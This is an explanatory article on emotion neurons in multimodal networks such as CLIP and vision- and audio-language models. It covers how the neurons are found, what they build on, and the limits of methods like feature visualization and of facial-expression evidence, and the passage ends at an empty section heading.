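# Emotion neurons in multimodal networks: how emotion concepts are built from simpler features and how to take them apart

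## Emotion neurons, the features beneath them and the test for a reusable part

An emotion neuron is a single unit in an artificial neural network that responds to many different cues for one emotion. One example is in CLIP, a system for matching pictures with captions that OpenAI announced in January 2021. This unit becomes active when CLIP processes a photograph of a smiling person or a picture showing only a word such as "joy". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a happiness neuron and reports dozens of other units that respond to an emotion in faces, body language, drawings and printed words. The surprise neuron responds even when most of the face is hidden, and also responds to slang such as "OMG!".

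A smile and the letters of "joy" have no shape or colour in common, so a unit that responds to both must depend on something more abstract than appearance. That unit may be built from simpler detectors for mouths or letters in earlier layers. The network may also use the unit to represent other emotions and, if it handles speech, a cheerful voice. Most researchers who study emotion neurons want to know whether networks contain such parts and reuse them.

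Neuroscientists observed such responses first. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and his co-workers reported human brain cells that respond to one person, such as the actress Halle Berry, in photographs, drawings and the written name. Researchers later called them concept cells. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) described an early software counterpart that handled only text. They trained a network to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews, and found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on this "sentiment neuron" classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units. Fixing the unit at a positive or negative value made the network write correspondingly favourable or unfavourable reviews.

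### How pictures, words and sound enter a network

A neural network computes in layers. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs one number, its activation for that input. Training sets the weights. The happiness neuron is in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network. That layer has roughly 2,560 neurons in RN50x4, the mid-sized version that Goh and colleagues studied.

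CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a list of numbers of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. Training proceeds in batches. In a batch of $N$ pairs, picture $i$ yields a vector $u_i$ and text $j$ a vector $w_j$, both scaled to length one, and CLIP computes a score for every combination:

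$$s_{ij} = e^{t}\,(u_i \cdot w_j)$$

The product $u_i \cdot w_j$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Training also adjusts the number $t$, which sets the scale of the scores. Of the $N^2$ scores, $N$ belong to true pairs and $N^2 - N$ to wrong pairings. Training then reduces this loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

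The left-hand term adds little to the loss when picture $i$ scores much higher with its own text than with any other text in the batch. The right-hand term does the same for text $i$ and the pictures. Researchers call the loss contrastive because it compares true pairs with wrong ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each true pair competes with 65,534 wrong ones. They chose this method because, in their comparison, a contrastive version learned about four times as efficiently as one that predicted the words of the caption.

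CLIP's loss has no term for emotion, but Goh and colleagues suggest that emotion units form because a small change in a face can change which caption fits, so a network that ignores expressions will score badly. CLIP's two encoders share no neurons, and their outputs are combined only in the final dot product. The happiness neuron is in the image encoder, so when it responds to "joy", it is responding to a picture of the word, without any input from the text encoder.

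A vision-language model combines images and text much earlier. It joins an image encoder to a large language model, which is a transformer. The transformer works on a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds. Within a layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, computes on each position separately. The image encoder turns patches of a picture into vectors, and a small connector converts these to the width of the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model that *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes, the patch vectors then enter the sequence like the vectors of any other token. The same layers and neurons then process both images and text. Audio-language models use an audio encoder in the same way,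 so cues such as pitch and loudness can reach the residual stream along with the words.

Qwen3-VL, which the 2026 emotion studies often use, has a connector that compresses each 2 × 2 block of patch features into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The model also takes features from several depths of the image encoder and injects them into the first three layers of the language model, according to *Counting Circuits* (2026). An emotional cue can therefore enter the language model at more than one layer, which makes it harder to identify the layer where the model forms an emotion.

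### Neurons, directions and learned features

It is not obvious what should count as a part of such a network. The neuron is the simplest candidate because it is already a unit of the architecture. Another candidate is a direction, which is a weighted sum of the activations of all the units in a layer. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. Researchers can calculate a direction from examples, as when they average a model's activations for angry faces and subtract a baseline to get an emotion vector for anger. They can also find directions without labels by using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active features out of many. A direction found this way is a learned feature, and researchers hope it has a single meaning.

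Directions are worth studying because a network can represent a concept without having a neuron for it. Staff at OpenAI noticed that CLIP could often recognise a photograph taken in San Francisco, but they found no San Francisco neuron, and the concept did not split neatly into units such as "California" and "city". They suspect the network encodes the concept as a direction or some more complicated shape.

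Neurons can also be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One CLIP neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and collaborators explored this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

Suppose, for example, that a layer has two neurons and must record three things: joy, bicycles and snow. It can give them the directions (−1, 0), (½, 0.87) and (½, −0.87), which lie 120 degrees apart. The first neuron then rises by half a unit for bicycles and by half a unit for snow, so anyone who studies it alone finds a puzzling bicycle-and-snow detector. A later layer can still recover the bicycle by multiplying each activation by the matching coordinate of the bicycle direction and adding the results. The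 sum is 1 when only a bicycle is present and −½ when only joy or only snow is present, and a threshold at zero removes the negative values. The scheme works less well when a bicycle and snow appear together, because their vectors add up to (1, 0) and the readings for both drop to ½.

Superposition therefore suits sparse features, which are absent from most inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that most potential collisions between such features never happen, while frequent features may need directions that overlap less with others. If so, a common cue such as a smile should be more likely to have its own neuron than a rarely pictured emotion such as jealousy.

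Elhage and collaborators expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but they were much less sure that the toy model's exact geometry would carry over. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that many learned features have substantially cleaner meanings than individual neurons. Neurons are still not arbitrary axes, since Goh and colleagues found those in CLIP easier to interpret than random directions. A study's answer can depend on whether it examines neurons or directions, because two inputs may activate different neurons and still share a direction.

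A response shows only that a unit goes along with an emotion, so researchers also intervene on the unit while the model is running.

Deactivation means setting chosen neurons to zero and measuring what the model can no longer do. Since any damage might lower performance, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, compare the drop in performance with the drop from deactivating an equally large random set of neurons.

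In steering, researchers either amplify chosen neurons, for instance by multiplying their activations by 1.5, or add a direction to the residual stream. They then measure whether the output moves toward the emotion. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) add an emotion vector at every image-token position while the model processes a face.

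Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model, say on an emotional picture, into a run on a neutral version of it, and measures how much of the emotional answer returns. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, give the standard measure as a fraction,

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{neutral}}}{F_{\text{emotional}} - F_{\text{neutral}}}$$

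where $F$ is the model's preference for the emotional answer over the neutral one, so that a value near 1 means the copied part restores the answer by itself.

### Labels from psychology, and what a face can show

Researchers take the emotion labels for this work from psychology. The most common set is the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Xing and colleagues use all six. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, use four of them plus a neutral category, because their speech and face datasets share these categories. Psychologists dispute the list. *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* records arguments that people across cultures recognise fewer than six expressions, and arguments that they can recognise more. It also reports that normal adults label a standard set of expression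 photographs correctly only about 80% of the time, which should temper expectations of any model.

Emotions can also be rated on two scales, valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how activated it is), instead of being sorted into categories. Fear and anger are close together on these scales because both are unpleasant and highly activated, while sadness has lower arousal. Researchers usually use the scales as a reference for comparison. Xing and colleagues, for example, calculate the main axes along which a model's emotion vectors differ and compare them with human ratings of valence and arousal.

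Goh and colleagues took a wider range of emotion words from the feeling wheel, which Gloria Willcox published in 1982 as an aid to emotional awareness. The wheel arranges everyday words for feelings in rings around a few core ones. The words they examined include "jealous" and "bored", which are not among Ekman's six emotions and may well have no single neuron in CLIP.

The Facial Action Coding System, by Ekman and Wallace Friesen, describes faces without naming any emotion. It assigns a number to each visible movement of the facial muscles, called an action unit. Action unit 1 raises the inner corners of the eyebrows, and action unit 4 lowers the brows. Both are part of the usual descriptions of fear and sadness. Action units are therefore good candidates for the simpler features beneath an emotion neuron, and people can identify them with a coding manual, independently of any model.

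According to the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, emotions don't have fixed signatures in the face, body or brain. "Anger" names a category of varied instances, which the brain assembles from bodily sensations, past experience and the situation. Goh and colleagues cite the theory when they suggest that CLIP's combinations of units may resemble the way basic emotions combine into complex ones. The comparison fits the theory poorly, because the idea that complex emotions are built from basic ones comes from the basic-emotion tradition, and Barrett rejects basic emotions as building blocks.

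Barrett also led the review that most limits what we can conclude from an emotion neuron. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) examined whether an observer can tell what a person feels from their face. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance predicts, but not most of the time. In a meta-analysis the review draws on, covering 47 studies and 3,599 participants, people showed the expected facial configuration in about 19% of emotional episodes, with a range of 15% to 25% across individual emotions.

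The step from a face back to a feeling is harder still. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{happy} \mid \text{smile}) = \frac{P(\text{smile} \mid \text{happy})\,P(\text{happy})}{P(\text{smile})}$$

and the denominator includes every smile of politeness, submission or embarrassment. Most published studies do not report how often an expression occurs without its emotion, so nobody can fill in the formula with confidence. Barrett and colleagues also describe a field study of 55 winning judo fighters. Only eight of them produced the full "Duchenne" smile, which supposedly marks real joy, and all eight did so during a social interaction.

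Later work supports the warning. Faces seem to carry some information about feelings, but not through one fixed configuration for each emotion. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed in response to detailed scenarios, and only three of 13 emotion categories (fear, happiness and surprise) showed moderate reliability and specificity. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences.

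An emotion neuron detects cues that people associate with an emotion. CLIP learned from captions, and the face datasets in later studies have labels that annotators chose by looking at pictures. Neither source records what the person felt. If the happiness neuron responds to an actor's forced smile, that response fits what its training rewarded. Goh and colleagues give the same caution about their own results.

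### Two questions and three tests

An emotion can consist of simpler features in two senses. First, neurons in earlier layers feed an emotion neuron, such as the one for happiness, each with its own weight. The path to the happiness neuron might run from edges through curves and mouth shapes to smiles. Second, units in a single layer near the end of the image network support a text such as "I feel jealous", each with its own weight. For this text, Goh and colleagues found mainly a unit for success and a unit for grumpy faces. The full list of the units' weights for a text is its attribution vector.

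In CLIP, how a unit is built depends on the weights leading into it, while how a word is expressed depends on the weights leading from the units toward the text. Knowing that jealousy is expressed as "success plus grumpy" doesn't explain how the network formed a grumpy unit, and tracing every weight into the grumpy unit wouldn't show that the unit is part of how jealousy is expressed. The two questions are easier to confuse in transformers, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. A direction found in layer 20 may have formed there, or an earlier layer may have added it and later ones left it in place.

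A reusable part is a unit or direction that keeps its meaning and effect across inputs, emotions or models. Three tests help determine whether a unit or direction is reusable.

One test of a reusable part is whether it responds to a single meaning across different forms of input. The happiness neuron does well on this test because it responds to happiness in photographs, drawings and words. The evidence should include weak responses as well as the few images that excite a unit most, since a polysemantic neuron can appear to have a single meaning when only its strongest responses are examined. Varied input is not enough to pass the test, since the Philadelphia neuron responds to many different pictures that have no common meaning.

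A second test is whether the part contributes to several emotions. A happiness neuron that supported only the word "happy" would be a label for the finished emotion, not an ingredient. Goh and colleagues found that a CLIP unit that responds to words and images connected with mental illness contributes to "stressed", "anxious" and "mad". A polysemantic neuron can pass this test by accident, because its unrelated meanings may support different emotions. Contributing to several emotions is therefore good evidence of reuse only if there is also evidence that the unit has a single meaning.

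The last test is whether the part keeps its effect in a new setting. In their comparison of speech and faces, Zhao and colleagues select neurons by a model's responses to emotional speech, deactivate them while the model judges faces, and check whether recognition of the same emotion gets worse. They would not accept overlap between the speech neurons and the face neurons as sufficient evidence. The same neurons might be active in both tasks by coincidence, or because both tasks end with the model choosing an answer from a list. The intervention also needs two controls. One is to deactivate random sets of the same size, to measure how much harm any deactivation does. The other is to test the remaining emotions, to see whether the harm is specific. If deactivating the anger neurons from speech lowers recognition of every facial emotion equally, those neurons probably serve the task in general.

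A part can pass some of these tests and fail others. An anger neuron that works for both voices and faces but contributes only to anger is reusable across senses but not across emotions. The 2021 work on CLIP mostly concerns whether a part has a single meaning and whether it contributes to several emotions, while the 2026 studies of speech, faces and different models mostly test transfer.

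## Finding the neurons that respond to an emotion in CLIP

CLIP's neurons aren't labelled with the emotions they respond to, so Goh and colleagues had to infer what each unit in the last convolutional layer detects from its responses. Their March 2021 study uses four fairly quick ways to inspect a neuron. For a few units, they also used a much slower method, labelling images by hand at every level of activation. The quick methods are good at suggesting what a neuron detects but much worse at ruling out that it also detects something else, and research since 2023 has made this weakness look more serious.

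### Top images, visualizations, words and captions

The simplest method is to run a large collection of images through CLIP and look at the ones that activate a neuron most. Because these are real images, they show how the neuron behaves on ordinary input, but they don't show which part of the image matters. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in InceptionV1, an older image network. Many of the images that most activated one neuron were clocks, although further tests showed that it responds to curves. Similarly, a neuron whose top images all show smiling people might respond to smiles, to teeth or to posed portraits.

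Feature visualization helps to separate such possibilities. It starts from random noise, calculates how to change each pixel to raise the neuron's activation, changes the pixels slightly and repeats. The finished image contains only what raised the activation, so a clock face should not appear if the curve alone matters. The method has trouble with neurons that respond to several kinds of cue. The image often shows a smile and some letters on top of each other, or only one of them.

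Goh and colleagues also rendered English words as pictures and ranked them by how strongly each activated a neuron, which is a quick way to check whether the neuron responds to writing. The top words for the happiness neuron included "joy". A "positivity" neuron responds to "Thank You" and to "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias". However, the researchers found no case where CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning, so the method would miss an emotion written in Chinese or Arabic. Some neurons also respond to spelling. One detects words ending in "-ing", and its top words could seem to share a theme if several happened to be related in meaning.

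The fourth method uses CLIP's text encoder to ask which captions a neuron supports. Goh and colleagues approximate CLIP's score for an image and a text as

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{x_{\text{img}}^{\top}\, W\, x_{\text{text}}}{\lVert x_{\text{img}}\rVert\,\lVert x_{\text{text}}\rVert}$$

where $x_{\text{img}}$ lists the activations of the image neurons, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the vector for the text and $W$ is a matrix of weights. The approximation ignores where things are in the image. If only one neuron is active, the score depends on how well the text matches that neuron. A hill-climbing search then makes small changes to a text and keeps those that raise the score.

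For the happiness neuron, this produced strings containing "smile" and "happiness", and for a sleepiness neuron, "falling asleep". The strings are mostly gibberish around a few relevant words. The researchers say they cherry-picked the published examples from sets of 28, so these show that a fitting text exists for each neuron, but not what a typical result looks like. The strings can also make a neuron's label less certain. The two published for a neuron that Goh and colleagues call "evil" contain "angry" three times and "evil" only once, so another team might well have called it an anger neuron.

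Some neurons help represent an emotion even though their top images have little to do with it. One neuron responds mainly to jails and prisoners, and its best-matching texts mention inmates and guilt, but it also helps represent "persecuted". A question-mark neuron contributes to "curious", and a neuron that mainly detects pornography seems to help represent arousal. Someone searching for emotion neurons by looking at top images would miss all of these. Goh and colleagues found them by starting with emotion words and calculating which neurons support each word.

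Other neurons respond to something narrower than an emotion. A "silly expression" neuron responds most to duckface pouts and peace signs. The researchers also count a "creative" neuron, which responds to art studios, as an emotion neuron, partly because some emotion wheels include creativity. Their figure of dozens of emotion neurons therefore depends on a broad definition of emotion.

Goh and colleagues sorted a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer to estimate how often a neuron has a clear meaning. They judged 76% to be interpretable and 18% to be polysemantic with interpretable facets, and could not make sense of the remaining 6%. The 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share runs from 64% to 88%, which is between 1,640 and 2,250 neurons if the sample is representative of RN50x4. The 6% is only three neurons, so the true share could plausibly be anything from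 1% to 17%. The sample covers neurons of all kinds, and emotion neurons may be clearer or less clear than the rest. The researchers also made these judgements themselves, and it is easier to find a label that seems to fit a neuron than to predict how the neuron will respond to a new image.

OpenAI's Microscope catalogue released visualizations of every neuron in RN50x4 and the images that activate each one most, which let outsiders check the neurons' labels.

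### Drawing one kind of cue at a time

Goh and colleagues developed faceted feature visualization for neurons that respond to several kinds of cue, such as faces and text. The method steers the generated image toward one kind of cue, called a facet, so it can produce one image of a face and another of writing for the happiness neuron.

The researchers first collect images of the chosen kind. For faces they used two photograph collections, FairFace and Flickr-Faces-HQ. They then train a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each unit in an earlier layer a weight, to distinguish these images from generic natural ones. Finally, they adjust an image $x$ to maximize

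$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Here $g$, the lower part of the network, maps the image $x$ to the earlier layer's activations, and $f$ maps those activations to the activation of the neuron under study. The left-hand term, $f(g(x))$, is therefore the objective of ordinary feature visualization.

In the right-hand term, the gradient $\nabla f(g(x))$ measures how much the neuron would respond to a small increase in each earlier unit. Multiplying the gradient entry by entry ($\odot$) with the units' activations estimates how much each unit contributes to the neuron for the current input. The vector $w$ holds the probe's weights, so the whole term is large when the units that excite the neuron are also typical of faces.

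Suppose the earlier layer has three units, which detect upturned mouths, spectacles and letters. The probe for faces gives them the weights (1, 1, −1). The happiness neuron responds to mouths and letters but not to spectacles, and its gradient is (2, 0, 2). Raising the mouth unit by 1 adds 2 to both the left-hand and right-hand terms, for a total gain of 4. Raising the spectacles unit changes neither term. Raising the letters unit by 1 adds 2 to the left-hand term and subtracts 2 from the right-hand term. Drawing a mouth therefore increases the total, but drawing spectacles or letters does not.

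A simpler objective would add $w^{\top}g(x)$, which rewards anything typical of a face. In the example, mouths would gain 3, but spectacles and letters would gain 1 each and could still appear in the image. Goh and colleagues tried this simpler objective and got far better images with their own. They think the gradient filters out features that are typical of the facet but irrelevant to the neuron.

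The face images for CLIP's emotion neurons show recognisable expressions, such as smiling, crying and wide-eyed shock. However, the objective rewards face features, so the method tends to produce something like a face for any neuron with even a slight connection to faces. The expression is therefore more informative than the presence of a face. To establish that a neuron responds to faces in practice, researchers have to measure its activation on photographs.

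### The mental illness neuron from strongest to weakest

Goh and colleagues examined what they call the mental illness neuron across its full range of activations. They divided that range into equal intervals and sampled a fixed number of images from each. The images came from a validation set with the same distribution as CLIP's training data. Extreme activations are so rare that filling the outermost intervals can require checking millions of images.

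A labeller then sorted the images into categories without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. Otherwise, knowing that an image was a strong activator might have made the labeller quicker to see distress in an ambiguous face. The labeller chose the categories with a hypothesis about the neuron in mind, and the blinding doesn't remove any bias from that choice. The sorted images were used to make a conditional probability plot, which shows the share of images in each category at each level of activation.

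Pictures of words produce the strongest activations. Some of the words name negative states ("depression", "anxiety", "lonely"), some concern treatment ("therapy", "psychology"), and others are insults such as "psycho". The neuron responds less strongly to images of drugs, faces that look sad or stressed, and the names of negative emotions. Its low to middle activations represent common feelings such as sadness. Sport, exercise and music events produce the most negative activations, and many images with negative activations show pets or travel.

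The label "mental illness" therefore describes the top of the range, and "low mood" might be a better name further down. The order runs from distress to enjoyment, but the network cannot use the lower half of that scale, because the ReLU function replaces every negative value with zero before the next layer receives it. The next layer receives the same zero whether the image shows a puppy or something only mildly unrelated to mental illness. The negative values still show which features lower the neuron's value through its incoming weights.

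The kinds of images that activate a neuron for East Africa change more sharply with activation strength. Its strongest activations come mostly from flags and country names, while its medium activations, which are much more common, seem to be mostly about people's ethnicity. Looking only at the top images would miss what the neuron usually responds to.

A conditional probability plot measures precision, the share of images at a given activation that belong to a category. It does not measure recall, the share of the category's images that activate the neuron strongly. The two can differ greatly because most images produce an activation near zero.

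Suppose that 1,000 images out of a million activate the neuron strongly, and that 900 of these concern mental illness. Precision is then 90%. If just 0.5% of the other 999,000 images also concern mental illness, there are about 5,000 relevant images that don't activate the neuron strongly, and recall is only 15%. The plot would hardly show this, because if the labeller saw 50 images from the interval near zero, there would be a 78% chance that none of them concerned mental illness.

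To measure recall, researchers have to collect images of the category first and then record how the neuron responds. Goh and colleagues did something close to this for a Donald Trump neuron, using photographs from an image search, although a search engine's top results may not be typical. They have no similar plot for the mental illness neuron. A strong activation is good evidence that an image concerns distress, but the existing plot doesn't show how often the neuron fails to respond to such images.

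It is also unclear how much the rare strong activations matter to the network. Cammarata and colleagues used the same kind of blind labelling on a curve neuron in 2020, and they suggest weighting each level of activation by its size and frequency. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output, even though strong activations were a tiny fraction of cases. The same calculation for the mental illness neuron would show how much of its output comes from clinical words and how much from ordinary sadness.

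### What the strongest images leave out

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much researchers miss if they look only at the images that activate a neuron most. They set each neuron of a ResNet-50 image classifier to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on 50,000 images. The top 100 images for a neuron accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect on average, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. The network belongs to the same family of architectures as RN50x4, but it is not a CLIP model.

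In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people can predict what activates a neuron in vision models, including a CLIP model. They showed people images that activate a neuron strongly and images that activate it weakly, then asked which of two new images activates it more. With the most extreme pairs and real images as examples, people were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme pairs on two networks, one of them a CLIP ResNet-50, accuracy dropped sharply. It fell close to chance when the examples were feature visualizations instead of real images. A label that seems obvious from a neuron's top images may therefore be a poor guide to the rest of its behaviour.

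Top images also cannot show that a label is too broad. If all of them show laughing people, then "laughter", "happiness" and "people" fit equally well. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 ways of scoring a label by making the label deliberately too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed, and the common practice of asking whether a label fits the top images was not among them. (They call this measure recall, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activation. Goh and colleagues treat the neuron as a detector of the label, so they call it precision.)

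The choice of images can also change the label. In one example from *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), an automatic labelling tool called the same neuron "python", "sculpture" or "reptiles" depending on how many images it used.

These results cast more doubt on most of CLIP's emotion neurons than on the mental illness neuron, because Goh and colleagues made conditional probability plots for only a few units. The evidence from faces, drawings and words supports the view that the happiness neuron responds broadly to happiness, but it doesn't rule out a second role at lower activations.

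### Visualizations that show the wrong thing

A feature visualization can look clear and still misrepresent what a unit responds to. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a small circuit that detects whether the network is processing a photograph or a visualization. They used it to make a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualization shows a doughnut. Doing this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

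Nobody has reason to think that CLIP contains such a circuit, so the team's test of an unaltered network is more relevant here. They visualized units in the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known class, and fed the visualizations back into the network. If a visualization of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. But in the first two thirds of the layers, its activations were about as different from those for cat photographs as the activations for cats are from those for aeroplanes. The similarity rose only in the last third.

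Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what such images can reveal. For neural networks in general, knowing exactly which inputs give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, does not guarantee a correct prediction of whether its activation on a new input will be closer to the highest or the lowest. Two neurons can share the image that activates them most and respond differently to every other input. The proof only rules out a guarantee, so a visualization may still be a good guide to a particular neuron.

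Geirhos and colleagues advise using visualizations to explore, not to confirm, and combining them with real images. Goh and colleagues did combine them, and their evidence from rendered words does not depend on visualization. The faceted images are weaker evidence. They come from the same kind of optimization, with an added preference for a chosen theme, and Geirhos and colleagues did not test them. If a faceted image for the happiness neuron shows a smile, that is a good reason to test the neuron on photographs of smiles, but the evidence should come from its responses to the photographs.

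Newer methods produce clearer pictures. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report in *VITAL* that older methods often fill the image with repetitive patterns on modern networks. Goh and colleagues had also struggled in 2021 to make visualization work on the largest CLIP models. *VITAL* adjusts the image until activations in the earlier layers are distributed as they are for real reference images, rather than maximizing the neuron's activation. It gives more weight to the features most relevant to the neuron. For a neuron inside the network, the reference images are patches that activate it strongly. The result is easier to understand, but any bias in the top images carries over to it, so it is no longer an independent check on them.

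### What later work has changed about CLIP's neurons

Some later evidence supports looking near the end of CLIP's image network. Zimmermann and colleagues found that, in the two CLIP models they tested, units in later layers were easier for people to interpret than units in earlier layers. This trend was much weaker when the same architectures were trained on ImageNet, a smaller dataset.

The idea that a neuron has one meaning has less support. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, studied the last-layer neurons of two larger CLIP models from the same family as RN50x4. In these models, a set of attention heads combines the neurons' activations into the final image vector, and each head can send a neuron's activation in a different direction. In one model, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7% to 66.9% when they replaced each neuron's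 contribution with a single direction, but did not fall when they gave each pair of neuron and head its own direction.

A neuron-head pair can have a narrower meaning than the neuron alone, though many pairs are still polysemantic. One neuron responds to butterflies, and its pairing with a particular head responds most to clothing with butterflies on it. A happiness neuron might similarly contribute slightly different things through different heads, although Bu and Gandelsman did not study emotions. Text labels can also mislead. The word that best matches one neuron in their study is "smileys", which would make it a candidate for an emotion neuron, but its top images just show people.

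Versions of CLIP that use a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network differ even more. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) traced how neurons in these models affect the output through later attention heads. Although each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, it typically supported several unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. Many neurons also encoded the same concept, so removing one revealed little because others compensated for it. The recognisable neurons for each common emotion described in 2021 may therefore be specific to CLIP's convolutional versions.

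Transformer versions of CLIP can still represent emotions as directions. *Representation Engineering* (2023) used pictures of a cartoon character to look for a direction between each of six emotions and a neutral expression in CLIP ViT-B/32. The directions detected the emotions with accuracies from 61% for disgust to 74% for happiness. These figures are probably somewhat too high because they come from the best of 12 layers for each emotion. A single cartoon face is also a much narrower test than the photographs, drawings and words that Goh and colleagues used.

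## Splitting an emotion word into CLIP neurons

English has far more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, but Goh and colleagues found that CLIP can recognise feelings that have no neuron of their own, such as jealousy. They attribute this to the network combining neurons, each of which can be used for other words too.

CLIP represents people in a similar way. Donald Trump has his own neuron, but most of the people CLIP recognises do not. The Trump neuron also responds weakly to Mike Pence and helps represent him.

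A few neurons can carry a lot of information. Goh and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs with a linear model that used an average of three neurons per class. The correct class was among the model's top five guesses 56.4% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guesses among 1,000 classes.

### From CLIP's score to a weight for each neuron

We can find how much one image neuron adds to a caption's score by working backwards from the dot product of the image and text vectors to the last convolutional layer.

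That layer computes activations for a grid of positions in the picture. Let $x_i$ list the activations of all its neurons at position $i$. CLIP reduces the grid to a single vector $y$ by attention pooling, which takes a weighted average over the positions and then applies a fixed linear map $V$:

$$y = V \sum_i A_i\, x_i$$

The weights $A_i$ are positive and add up to 1. CLIP computes them by comparing each position with the average over the whole picture, so they differ from picture to picture.

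Now suppose that the activations are the same at every position, and call them $x_{\text{img}}$. The weighted average is then $x_{\text{img}}$ whatever the weights are, and $y = V x_{\text{img}}$, apart from constant terms. The dot product with the text vector is $x_{\text{img}}^{\top} V^{\top} x_{\text{text}}$. Writing $W$ for $V^{\top}$ and dividing by the lengths of the vectors gives the same formula that Goh and colleagues used to search for a neuron's best captions:

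$$\text{logit} \approx \frac{x_{\text{img}}^{\top}\, W\, x_{\text{text}}}{\lVert x_{\text{img}}\rVert\,\lVert x_{\text{text}}\rVert}$$

A logit is a score before the model converts it into a probability. This one is bilinear, meaning that its numerator is linear in either the image vector or the text vector when the other is fixed.

Real pictures vary from place to place, so the formula leaves out the effect of attention pooling. A smile in one corner may get a large or a small weight depending on the rest of the picture. A neuron can also change the score by shifting the weights toward the place where it is active, which the formula cannot represent. CLIP also divides by the length of $y$, while the formula divides by the length of $x_{\text{img}}$. Goh and colleagues call the approximation "somewhat extreme" but think it captures the structure that matters.

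The formula is useful because the text part can be calculated by itself. If $a = W x_{\text{text}}$, the numerator becomes a sum over image neurons:

$$x_{\text{img}}^{\top} W x_{\text{text}} = \sum_k a_k\, x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$, and $a_k$ is the amount that each unit of activation adds to the match with the text. The vector $a$ is the attribution vector for that text, and researchers can compute it without showing CLIP any images. Because ReLU activations are never negative, a neuron with a negative $a_k$ can only lower the match.

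In this example with invented numbers, the attribution vector for "jealous" gives 0.9 to a success neuron, 0.8 to a grumpy neuron and 0.1 to a heart neuron. Three pictures activate these neurons as follows.

| Picture (invented) | Success | Grumpy | Heart | Weighted sum | Divided by image length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grumpy face beside a trophy | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3.4 | 1.20 |
| Winner holding a paper heart | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.85 |
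| Grumpy face alone | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.80 |

For the trophy picture, the weighted sum is 0.9 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4, and the length of its activation vector is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83, so its score is 3.4 / 2.83 ≈ 1.20. It scores highest because it activates both heavily weighted neurons.

Dividing by length means that a neuron with a small positive weight can lower a picture's score if it is active enough relative to the others. For example, adding a large heart to the trophy picture, so that its activations are (2, 2, 3), raises the weighted sum to 3.7 but lowers the divided score to 0.90. This can change how pictures rank for one caption, but not how captions rank for one picture, because the image length is then the same for every caption.

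### Choosing a few neurons for each word

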